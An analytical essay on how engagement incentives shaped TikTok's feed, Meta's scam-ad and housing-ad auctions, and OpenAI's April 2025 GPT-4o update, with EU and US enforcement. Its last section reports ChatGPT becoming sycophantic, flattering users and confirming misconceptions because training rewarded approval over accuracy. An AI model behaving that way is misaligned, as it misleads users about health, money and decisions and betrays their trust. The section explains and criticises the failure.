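TikTok changed its feed to reduce repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but in a test that began in 2021, it withheld the change from 10 percent of its US users, about 15 million people. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, alleges that TikTok wanted to see whether the change reduced the time people spent on the app, as Carville and Mekelburg (2026) report in *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens*.

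One of those users was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) describes TikTok's internal review of his account. He had viewed more than 7,500 videos in his last two weeks, 73 percent of them about sadness or personal struggles. According to the review, the company's protections against filter bubbles "did not take effect on this user by design". This doesn't establish that the videos caused his death, or that the protections would have prevented it.

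TikTok confirmed that some users keep the original version during its tests, but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them. A company needs a comparison group to learn whether a safety feature works, but it doesn't need 15 million people to measure time spent. If the standard deviation of daily use across users were 80 minutes, a group of 1.5 million would be enough to measure the change in average use to within about eight seconds. A larger group would make sense for studying rare outcomes such as self-harm, but that isn't what New York says TikTok was testing.

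### How the Digital Services Act reaches a target

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law on online platforms, doesn't forbid companies to rank videos by viewing time. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and TikTok has 170 million, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026). Article 34 requires these platforms to assess at least once a year how their design, including their recommendation software, could harm users' well-being. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable and effective steps to reduce the risks.

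The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties. It can demand internal data, order interim measures if users face urgent and serious harm, and make a company's promises legally binding. It can also fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. ByteDance doesn't publish its turnover, but it reportedly hoped for as much as $186 billion in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). Six percent of that would be about $11 billion.

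### TikTok Lite

In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a version of the app that uses less data, in Spain and France. Users could earn points for watching videos, liking them, following creators and inviting friends, as EUbusiness reports in *Tiktok accedes to EU demand to withdraw Lite Rewards*. They could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers, so TikTok was in effect paying people to raise its engagement figures.

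The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess a feature's risks before launch if the feature is likely to have a critical effect on those risks. On April 17 the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to provide its risk assessment for the rewards feature, and TikTok missed the deadline. On April 22 the Commission opened formal proceedings and threatened to suspend the feature across the EU. TikTok had restricted the rewards to adults, but the Commission doubted that its age checks would keep children out.

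TikTok itself suspended the rewards within days, and later offered to withdraw them from the EU permanently. It also promised not to launch any other programme that would get round the withdrawal. On August 5 the Commission made both promises binding, so breaking either would breach the DSA. The proceedings lasted 105 days, according to Tech Monitor. TikTok did not admit breaking the law, according to ABC News' *TikTok agrees to withdraw rewards feature after EU raised concerns*.

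The case did not change the main objective of TikTok's software. A user in Madrid no longer earned points for watching videos, but the software still treated longer viewing as a sign of interest.

### The case against the main feed

The Commission opened a wider investigation of TikTok on February 19, 2024, two months before it acted on TikTok Lite. It took almost two years to reach preliminary findings on addictive design. These findings are formal charges that the company can contest.

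The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) criticizes infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalized feed. The Commission said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also said the screen-time tools were easy to dismiss and the parental controls took time and skill to set up. It wanted TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks (including at night) and adapt its recommendations.

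TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". According to RTÉ, it pointed to the 60-minute setting and to a guided meditation that interrupts teenagers' feeds after 10 p.m. It also argued that screen time has only a weak effect on the risk of encountering harmful content and abuse. This second defense undermines the first, because if screen time matters little, prompts about it can't protect users much. It also doesn't address the concern about sleep, since people can lose sleep watching harmless videos.

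On November 6, 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings on how TikTok chooses videos for its feed. It was concerned about "rabbit holes", in which people who watch a few videos about sadness or body image are shown more and more of them. Martin reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (2026) that investigators analyzed about 20,000 videos with psychologists and other experts. The investigators chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. One official said the investigation was "addressing a business model".

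TikTok identified part of the problem in its 2025 risk assessment, which described "Concentrated Content", meaning videos that may do harm through repetition. It rated the wider category of engagement risks as "Medium-High" before safeguards and "Medium" after them. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out a gap in the evidence for the lower rating. TikTok cited its removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges, but the safeguard against repetition deals with videos that TikTok allows. As with the 60-minute prompt, TikTok was not measuring whether the tool worked, because the number of removals doesn't show whether a teenager still gets five permitted videos about sadness in a row.

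The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for and to stop using viewing time to choose recommendations, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). The Commission also wants easier controls and regular tests of the algorithm. Pressing "not interested" may not change the feed much now, because the software gives more weight to viewing time.

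As a simplified example, suppose a video's score is the number of seconds the software predicts a user will watch, minus 10 if the user has pressed "not interested" on similar videos. For a user who has pressed it on sad videos, a sad video with a predicted 40 seconds scores 30 and a cooking video with a predicted 20 seconds scores 20, so the sad video still comes first. Without viewing time, the sad video would score −10 and the cooking video 0, so the cooking video would come first.

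This would be a deeper change than any limit on hours because it would alter the ranking score. But most people seldom use buttons like "not interested", so TikTok would have little data on what many of them want. It might then rely more on likes, which the Commission also blames for rabbit holes. None of the changes the Commission has suggested would stop TikTok from rejecting new features that reduce viewing time, or from paying staff to increase it.

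TikTok replied that the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements and that users already have direct control over what they see. The company can now examine the evidence and respond in writing. AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026) reports that a fine could follow in 2027 and that the Commission is also investigating Facebook and Instagram over the same effects.

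The Commission has also proposed a law, the KIDS Act, that would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Its effect would depend heavily on the word "solely", since a platform could add one survey question to its formula and give it hardly any weight. Dittmer (2026) argues in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that redesigning these feeds will take binding rules, not quick fixes.

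In the United States, TikTok settled with Alabama in September 2026. *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million* (Huamani, 2026) describes terms for teenagers much like those in Meta's consent judgment, including the two-hour daily limit. Part of the payment depends on whether enough other states also settle. European officials told Martin that the Alabama deal "does not go as deep" into recommendations as their own case.

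### Why the feed took longer than the rewards

The Commission took 105 days to end the rewards and 991 days to reach preliminary findings on rabbit holes. As of early December 2026, it had not made a final decision on the feed.

Part of the difference between the two cases is what the Commission had to prove. TikTok Lite had no risk assessment, which was a breach in itself, so officials didn't have to show that anyone had become addicted. TikTok had filed assessments of its main feed, so the Commission had to show that they were inadequate and that the safeguards didn't work. Officials told Martin they spent two and a half years building their investigative tools. They may also have moved carefully because a court could overturn the first decision of this kind. The Commission already had warnings when it started, including research on TikTok's rabbit holes that Amnesty International published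 in November 2023.

Withdrawing the rewards also cost TikTok much less than changing its algorithm would. The rewards were a few weeks old and ran in two countries, so few teams or revenue forecasts can have depended on them. VideoWeek (2026) argued that changing the algorithm could have a "huge impact" on TikTok's business, because rivals have already copied the endless feed and only the algorithm is unique. Both path dependence and deliberate profit-seeking predict that a company will give up a new feature more easily than its main product.

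Delay can also save a company money. Suppose that changing the feed would cost ByteDance profits equal to 2 percent of its turnover each year. Leaving the feed unchanged during three years of proceedings would save it 6 percent of a year's turnover, as much as the largest possible fine. The Commission considers the length of a breach when it sets a fine, but the maximum doesn't rise with each year of delay. After a final decision, the Commission can add daily penalties until the company complies. Those would work more like Wells Fargo's growth cap, because they would cost the company more the longer it delayed.

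### The Dutch ruling on Meta's feeds

A Dutch case suggests that the clarity of a rule matters more than the age of the feature. Under Article 38 of the DSA, large platforms must offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't use a profile of the user. Facebook and Instagram had such feeds, but the feeds were hard to find, and the apps went back to the personalized feed when people reopened them.

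Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta in a fast-track procedure. On October 2, 2025, a few weeks before a national election, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Meta was undermining users' freedom of choice. It gave Meta two weeks to make the feed not based on profiling easy to reach and to keep it on for Dutch users who chose it. If Meta failed to comply, it would owe €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal and argued that the Commission should handle such questions to keep the rules the same across the EU.

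The court could act quickly on a long-established feed because it only had to decide whether Meta was really offering the choice that the law requires, not whether personalization harms anyone. The maximum penalty can't have been much of a threat, since it was less than Facebook earned in an hour even in 2020.

The ruling made it easier for people to leave the personalized feed but did not change what that feed ranks for. As with Instagram's optional tools, anyone who never changes the setting still gets the personalized feed. More people may switch before an election, but Meta can comply fully even if most of its users do not.

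## Meta's advertising system

Facebook and Instagram rank advertisements as well as posts. This ranking led to two harms, which Meta handled differently. Managers told staff who were trying to remove scam ads to limit how much revenue the company lost as a result. When the US government sued over software that showed housing ads to some groups more than others, Meta changed how the software bids.

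### How the auction picks an audience

An advertiser gives Meta an objective, such as clicks or sales, a budget and a target group, such as adults in one city. Each time Meta could show an ad to somebody in that group, it runs an instant auction among all the ads aimed at that person. The highest bid doesn't necessarily win. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) explains that Meta also predicts how likely the person is to respond, so the audience depends on Meta's predictions as well as the advertiser's choices. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

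total value = bid × predicted response rate + quality score

Most advertisers set only a budget, and Meta's software bids for them. It doesn't tell them what it bid for each person.

Suppose a landlord wants to show an apartment ad to two users, Ana and Ben. The ad has a bid of $10 and a quality score of 0.05, and the best rival ad has a total value of 0.30. Meta predicts a 3 percent chance that Ana will click on the landlord's ad, so its total value for her is 10 × 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.35, and it wins. For Ben the prediction is 2 percent, so the total is 0.25 and the ad loses. Only Ana learns about the apartment. If people with Ben's habits mostly belong to one race or sex, that group will see fewer apartment ads, even though neither Meta nor the landlord intended it.

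The same formula can concentrate scam ads on the people who fall for them. When someone clicks on a scam ad, the software may predict more clicks on similar ads, which then win more of that person's auctions. Meta's staff knew that people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them.

### What Meta knew about scam ads

In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz reported on a cache of Meta's internal documents in the first story collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024, Meta projected that 10.1 percent of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, including illegal casinos and prohibited medical products. Staff estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. Those ads brought in about $7 billion a year.

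Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10.1 percent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because, he said, it counted many legitimate ads. He added that Meta had later arrived at a lower number, but he declined to give it. The estimate is therefore best treated as an upper limit, though his objection doesn't obviously apply to the $7 billion figure.

Meta was slow to treat scam ads as a serious harm. In 2022 it classed them as a "low severity" problem and told staff to focus on scammers who impersonated celebrities or big brands, because those scams could upset advertisers and public figures. In 2023, safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports each week about fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of those reports. By May 2025, safety staff believed that Meta's platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in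 the United States.

Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95 percent chance of fraud. Of 100 advertisers at exactly that threshold, 95 would be scammers and 5 honest, so a company that draws the line there treats banning one honest business as being as bad as leaving 19 scammers in place. Some caution is reasonable, because a ban can ruin a small business. But Meta also loses revenue when it bans honest advertisers, while its users are the ones who lose money to the scammers it doesn't ban.

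Meta also gave big spenders more chances. A small advertiser had to be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked.

### Charging suspected scammers more

For suspects below the 95 percent threshold, Meta introduced "penalty bids" in 2024. A likely scammer had to pay more to win an auction.

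Suppose a group of suspected scammers used to buy 1,000 blocks of ads at $10 each, for $10,000. With the penalty, they buy 700 blocks at $13, for $9,100. The number of scam ads falls by 30 percent, but Meta's income from them falls by only 9 percent, and other advertisers can buy the remaining 300 blocks.

Stone said the penalty was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. He said tests in the months after the launch found fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue overall. If so, Meta gave up some money to reduce scams. But it also earned more from each scam ad that still won an auction, which gave it a conflict of interest in deciding how high to set the penalty.

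### The limit on lost revenue

In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted questionable advertisers was not allowed to take any action that could cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of its total revenue, according to a February document. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the team's manager wrote.

Meta's revenue for those six months was $90 billion, so the limit was $135 million. The riskiest scam ads brought in about $3.5 billion every six months. If no other ads replaced that revenue, the team could have removed less than 4 percent of these scam ads before reaching the limit. In practice it could have removed fewer, because honest ads it blocked by mistake also counted toward the limit.

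Stone said the 0.15 percent figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's other plans partly support his account. After a meeting with Zuckerberg in October 2024, executives aimed to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1 percent to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025. That cut of 2.8 percentage points is almost 19 times the 0.15 percent figure. Meta could have reached the target and stayed within the limit only if other ads replaced most of the lost revenue, or if the limit applied to one team for a short time.

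The executives' later goals were less ambitious, at 6 percent by the end of 2026 and 5.8 percent in 2027. Even if Meta met them, it would still earn more than 5 percent of its revenue from ads that broke its own rules.

### When a fine deters

Meta's staff compared the income from scam ads with the likely fines. One document treated fines as certain and put them at up to $1 billion. According to another, from November 2024, Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that "present higher legal risk". At that rate it would earn back a $1 billion fine in about 52 days. The same document recorded that Meta's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation, rather than voluntarily vet advertisers more thoroughly. Meta spokesman Andy Stone denied that this was company policy.

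A company that cares only about money will remove the ads if

probability of a fine × size of the fine > income lost by removing the ads

Meta would probably lose well under $7 billion a year by removing scam ads, because the next-highest bidder in the auction would take each space, usually for somewhat less. The table shows how much this reduces the lost income.

| Share of the $7 billion that other ads replace | Yearly income lost | Yearly fine needed if it is certain | Yearly fine needed if the chance is one in four |
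|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7 billion | Over $7 billion | Over $28 billion |
| Half | $3.5 billion | Over $3.5 billion | Over $14 billion |
| Nine-tenths | $0.7 billion | Over $0.7 billion | Over $2.8 billion |

In the last row, a guaranteed fine of $1 billion a year would be enough to deter Meta, but a single $1 billion fine for three years of scam ads would not, because Meta would have saved $2.1 billion by leaving the ads up.

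Even a very large fine can fail to deter Meta from running scam ads if the amount doesn't depend on how many remain. Suppose halving the ads would cost Meta $1 billion a year, and regulators would impose the same fine either way. Meta would then lose $1 billion a year by halving them, whether the fine was $1 billion or $20 billion. Having to repay the victims would be a better deterrent, because each scam that Meta prevented would save it money.

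The plan that executives showed Zuckerberg was similar. Instead of cracking down rapidly, Meta would concentrate on countries where it feared regulators would act soon. The theory of deliberate profit-seeking predicts this, since the executives accepted that the ads did harm and chose where to act based on legal risk.

Penalties against Meta have since grown. In October 2026 the company set aside a reserve of undisclosed size for a $25 billion penalty in New Mexico (Rijo, 2026, *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*). Its consent judgment over teenagers could cost $17.1 billion. Neither concerns scam ads, but an executive repeating the 2024 calculation would have reason to allow for penalties of more than $1 billion.

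### The crackdown on Chinese advertisers

Fraud is hard to stop because scammers change their methods once a company starts catching them, but a brief crackdown in 2024 suggests that Meta could have done much more to limit it.

China blocks Facebook and Instagram for its citizens but lets Chinese companies advertise on them abroad. In 2024 those companies spent over $18 billion with Meta, and Meta calculated that about 19 percent of the money came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team cut that share to 9 percent in the second half of the year.

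Managers then asked the team to pause its work "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", according to a late 2024 document. Meta disbanded the team and again let new Chinese advertising agencies onto its platforms. By the middle of 2025, the banned share was back up to about 16 percent.

Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order its disbanding. He said Zuckerberg's instruction was to "redouble efforts" against scams everywhere, including in China. Reuters could not establish what Zuckerberg had said, so the document is weak evidence of his motives. But managers wrote in February 2025 that they would stop trying to bring Chinese ads up to the standard of other countries and would only "maintain the % of global harm". Stone later described this as a choice to focus on the most serious harms worldwide.

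Staff gave a more direct reason in an exchange that May. They had found 800 advertising accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month, mostly under special protections that Meta gave its Chinese partners. When someone asked whether Meta would punish the partners, a colleague answered no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for just $2.8 million of the monthly total, and even then wanted to check that the ad growth staff wouldn't object. In this case, concern about growth affected enforcement decisions even though Meta had a separate safety team.

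### Lawsuits over scam ads

Stone told Reuters for its first story that Meta had cut users' reports of scam ads by 58 percent in 18 months and had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. The fall may reflect fewer scams, but users may also stop reporting scams after seeing Meta ignore their reports.

After the story appeared, two US senators asked federal regulators to investigate, and several lawsuits followed or continued in 2026. A major obstacle for people suing Meta is Section 230, a US law that generally protects online companies from liability for what other people post. The Consumer Federation of America argued in July that the law does not give Meta "sweeping immunity" (MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026)). Facebook users told an appeals court that month that Meta "has the capacity to combat deceptive Facebook ads" (MediaPost's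 *Facebook Users To Court* (2026)). Meta argues, in part, that its terms of service don't promise the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content away from users (MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026)).

Some of these suits may fail. Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads* describes a case that two financial professionals brought after scammers impersonated them in ads. The judge called Meta's arguments for dismissing it "very compelling".

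Rhode Island sued Meta in October 2026, alleging that it profited from scam ads and helped create them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). The second allegation could matter more, because Section 230 shields platforms from liability for content that others made. Horwitz had tested Meta's controls by placing ads that promised a 10 percent weekly investment return, and Meta's systems offered to improve the ads with AI.

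### Skewed delivery of housing ads

In the fraud cases, the advertiser sets out to do harm. Housing ads can do harm even when the advertiser behaves well, as in the example of Ana and Ben.

Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues provided the first strong evidence of this in *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019). They bought pairs of Facebook ads that differed in content but had the same target audience, so any difference in who saw them came from Facebook's delivery, not the advertiser's targeting. Facebook doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, so the team built audiences in which a person's location indicated their likely race. Delivery was skewed by both race and sex.

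Facebook had already changed the tools that advertisers use to choose an audience, under a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance. Outside researchers later tested the altered tools and found that demographic bias persisted. Limiting the audiences a landlord can choose doesn't correct the predictions that decide who sees the ad.

The US housing department investigated Facebook and charged it with discrimination. The case went to the Justice Department, which sued Meta on June 21, 2022. The two sides had already agreed on a settlement, and a court approved it six days later. According to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta had to stop using one of its audience tools for housing ads, offer housing advertisers no targeting options based on protected characteristics such as race, and build a new system to correct skewed ad delivery. It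 also paid $115,054, the highest penalty the Fair Housing Act then allowed. At its 2025 rate of revenue, Meta earns that in about 20 seconds, so the penalty can't have persuaded it to make these changes.

### The Variance Reduction System

Meta's answer was the Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who see a housing ad with those who could have seen it. The "eligible" audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta in the past 30 days. People who see more ads count for more. The variance is half the sum of the differences between each group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the ad's impressions, meaning the times Meta showed it:

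variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

For example:

| Group | Eligible share | Delivered share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 15% | 8% | 7 points |
| Hispanic | 20% | 15% | 5 points |
| White | 55% | 67% | 12 points |
| Other | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

The differences add up to 24 points, and the variance is half of that, 12 percent. If the ad had 2,000 impressions, Meta would have to move 240 of them from white users to Black and Hispanic users to match the eligible audience. The sum is halved because it counts each moved impression twice.

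Once an ad is running, the system repeatedly measures its variance and uses a multiplier to raise or lower the bid for each potential viewer. If Meta multiplied the landlord's $10 bid for Ben by 1.5, the ad's total value would be 15 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.35. That would beat the rival's 0.30, and Ben would see the apartment ad.

The software that adjusts the bids uses a numerical summary of Ben's profile and the ad's latest variance, but doesn't receive his race or sex. Meta measures variance by sex from what users report about themselves, and by race from estimates based on surnames and zip codes. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system works, the result is the same as if it had used race and sex directly.

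In January 2023 Meta and the government agreed on how many housing ads had to stay within set limits. Imana and colleagues list the required shares:

| Limit on variance | Ads with at least 300 impressions | Ads with at least 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

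Of every 100 housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, 19 could exceed the 10 percent limit for race without putting Meta in breach.

### What the outside reviewer could check

The consulting firm Guidehouse checked Meta's compliance. Meta proposed the firm and paid it, with the government's consent. Every four months, Meta sent Guidehouse totals for each housing ad, and the firm recalculated the variance for sex and estimated race.

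This check could catch an arithmetic error but could do little to verify Meta's totals. Guidehouse had no privileged access to Meta's data on individual users and ran no test ads. It instead supplemented its analysis with an artificial dataset it created to represent ten days of housing ads. It also received no information about ad prices, so it couldn't have noticed if the new system made ads more expensive.

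The targets had gaps too. They were based on impressions, so an ad that 100 men saw once each and one woman saw 100 times would have no variance by sex. They also gave every ad the same weight, however many impressions it had. Imana and colleagues tested the possible effect of this on 32,867 political ads, for which Meta publishes figures. If Meta exempted the largest 19 percent of those ads, 78.9 percent of all impressions would escape the correction. They found no evidence that Meta had exempted large ads in this way.

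### Did more people see the ads?

Imana and colleagues tested the system with 36 pairs of identical ads. In each pair, they labeled one as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and left the other unlabeled. Meta requires the label on real housing ads, so they used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Each ad ran for a day on a budget of $20 and targeted a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters with equal numbers of Black and white men and women.

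The system met the settlement's requirements. Variance by race was above 10 percent in all 18 comparisons without the system and below 10 percent in all 18 with it, including 15 below 5 percent. Variance by sex was mostly low already. The researchers couldn't see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the audiences of the labeled ads. This makes those ads look closer to the target than they may have been, but it probably doesn't explain such a large change.

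But for the same budget, the ads reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12 percent. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, which the researchers expected Meta to show mostly to Black women, both groups saw less of the ad. Philosophers call it leveling down when a change makes a distribution more equal without making anyone better off. If real housing ads respond in the same way, groups that used to miss out will make up a larger share of the people who see an apartment ad, but some of those groups may still see fewer of these ads than before.

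The researchers also split the $20 into four campaigns of $5, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. These campaigns reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. Landlords couldn't split their budgets this way because they don't know their audience's race and the settlement barred Meta from letting them target by it. Meta could do it for them, using its own estimates of race.

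### After the settlement ended

Court oversight was due to last until June 27, 2026, according to the Justice Department. Little public evidence shows what Meta has done with the system since. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, compared the June 28 and August 1 versions of Meta's help page for these ads. Only 2 of the page's 39 sentences had changed, and it still included advice on fixing rejected housing ads. So Meta kept the housing category for at least a month, but it could weaken the bid adjustments behind the category without removing it.

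The Fair Housing Act still applies, which gives Meta a reason to leave the system running. Outsiders could also check whether it is running. Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of ads without Meta's help, and at $20 an ad the pairs cost at most $1,440. If a labeled ad now reached the same skewed audience as an unlabeled one, it would probably mean that Meta had turned the system down or off.

### Why the outcomes differed

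Meta adjusted its auction for both problems, using penalty bids to raise the price for suspected scammers and the Variance Reduction System to change bids for housing ads. Meta had to meet numerical targets for housing ads under a court's supervision, but it set its own targets for scam ads and could weigh them against revenue.

The law explains part of this. Section 230 is a more natural defense for scam ads, because scams begin with someone else's content, while the housing case concerned Meta's own choice of who would see an ad. Housing skew is also easier to correct, because landlords, unlike scammers, don't disguise themselves to get past the system.

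Money probably mattered as well. With the correction, a landlord who budgets $20 still spends about $20 but reaches fewer people, so Meta's revenue hardly changes, at least at first. But banning a scammer removes that advertiser's whole budget from the auction, and Meta loses whatever other advertisers don't make up.

Meta also voluntarily extended the Variance Reduction System to job and credit ads, but without the legally binding targets it had for housing ads. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad under each label. With no label, 60 to 65 percent of the people who saw the ad were Black. The housing label lowered that share to 43 or 44 percent, close to the estimated baseline of 42 percent, but under the job and credit labels it was still 55 to 60 percent. This was one ad shown to three audiences, so the exact figures may not apply to other ads. Still, Meta already had software that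 could correct the skew and seems to have applied it much more weakly where no court could enforce a target.

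## ChatGPT and the reward for pleasing users

Meta, YouTube and TikTok rank what other people have made, but a chatbot writes its own replies, so a reward for pleasing users can change what it tells them about their health, work or families. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users immediately complained of absurd flattery. OpenAI withdrew the update within days but took much longer to deal with the earlier version it restored.

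### How approval becomes a reward

A language model first learns to predict text. Engineers then train it on examples of good answers, and then with reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals rate each response, and training makes responses like the highest-rated ones more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the things the company tries to reward, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The weight on each signal shapes how the model behaves.

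Users' approval affects this training in at least two ways. People can click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply. OpenAI also showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices, according to a Wall Street Journal story republished by To Vima.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek approval at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. It includes flattery, and OpenAI also counts replies that fuel a user's anger or urge them to act on impulse. In its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI tells them not to be sycophantic.

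People often reward sycophancy without meaning to, because they usually can't tell whether the answer to their question is right. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a 2023 study by Anthropic, a rival developer, that used 266 common misconceptions. Models trained to predict human preferences often favored a well-written answer that confirmed the misconception over a more accurate one.

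As a simplified example, suppose the reward for a reply is

reward = quality + w × approval

where w is the weight on approval. A user asks whether to put their savings into a café that serves soggy cereal. An honest reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If w is 0.5, the honest reply earns 1.05 and the flattering one 0.95, so training favors honesty. If w is 1, the scores are 1.3 and 1.4, and training favors flattery.

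The model starts to flatter users when w passes 0.75. Suppose w is 0.5 and three teams each make a change that raises it by 0.1. Any one change takes w only to 0.6, so a test of that change alone would find nothing wrong. All three together take w to 0.8, and the model flatters users.

### The April update

OpenAI's explanation is similar. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, among other things. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

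Before a launch, OpenAI runs the new model on fixed sets of test prompts, has experts try it, and then gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test. The model did well on the test prompts, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some of the expert testers said its behavior felt "slightly off". None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance.

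OpenAI had to choose between favorable numbers and a few experts' impressions. It launched the model because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". An A/B test based on approval was unlikely to catch the problem, because it measured the same kind of approval the model had been trained to get.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback. It published the fuller account on May 2.

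Few companies publish this much about a failed launch, and OpenAI's admission that managers overrode their own testers is credible because it reflects badly on the company. But in both accounts, OpenAI describes the episode as a failure of measurement and says little about what it wanted from the update.

### What employees told The New York Times

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation published in November 2025, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. It reports that in early 2023 Nick Turley, who became the head of ChatGPT, brought in a firm to measure its audience. He said this was controversial because OpenAI's researchers didn't see why it mattered how many people used their work. By April 2025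 the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

Engineers made many candidate versions of the April update, and the one that did best in A/B tests was known as HH. The newspaper's account of what happened next differs from OpenAI's in several ways:

| | OpenAI's accounts | The New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test | Users liked the new version | Users liked HH and were also more likely to return daily, according to four employees |
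| Internal testers | Some found it "slightly off", but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing | The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to flatter and to prolong conversations, and started a Slack channel about sycophancy, according to three employees |
| The version OpenAI restored | "More balanced" | A late-March version, GG, that was also sycophantic |

The first difference is mostly one of detail, since OpenAI had said that its A/B tests track "usage patterns", which include return rates. But it matters because it shows that approval and engagement affected the update at different stages. Thumbs-up clicks helped shape the model's behavior in training, and return rates then helped HH beat the other candidates.

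The accounts also differ on who knew what. If the three employees are right, OpenAI launched HH after its own specialists had identified the problem. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, because OpenAI's phrase, "tone and style", could cover a complaint that a model gushes. Either way, the specialists could give their opinion but could not block the launch.

Georgetown Law also points to the departure of many safety researchers in the year before the update and to reports of shorter safety testing. These probably contributed less, because people at OpenAI noticed the flattery and the company overruled them.

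### The version OpenAI put back

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic. One of these was GG, which OpenAI had just made the default again. GG was better than earlier versions at math, science and coding, and the company didn't want to lose those gains.

GG is a better example of lock-in than HH. OpenAI withdrew HH only about three days after completing its release, but GG remained the basis of the default model until August, more than three months after Altman publicly acknowledged the problem. OpenAI adjusted the system prompt in the meantime, though it later wrote that system prompts affect a model's behavior less than further training does.

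The recorded reason for keeping GG was its technical ability, and nothing published shows that managers kept it for its flattery. But they had a commercial reason to be careful with GPT-4o. The Wall Street Journal reported that people inside the company credited the model with large increases in daily users in 2024 and 2025.

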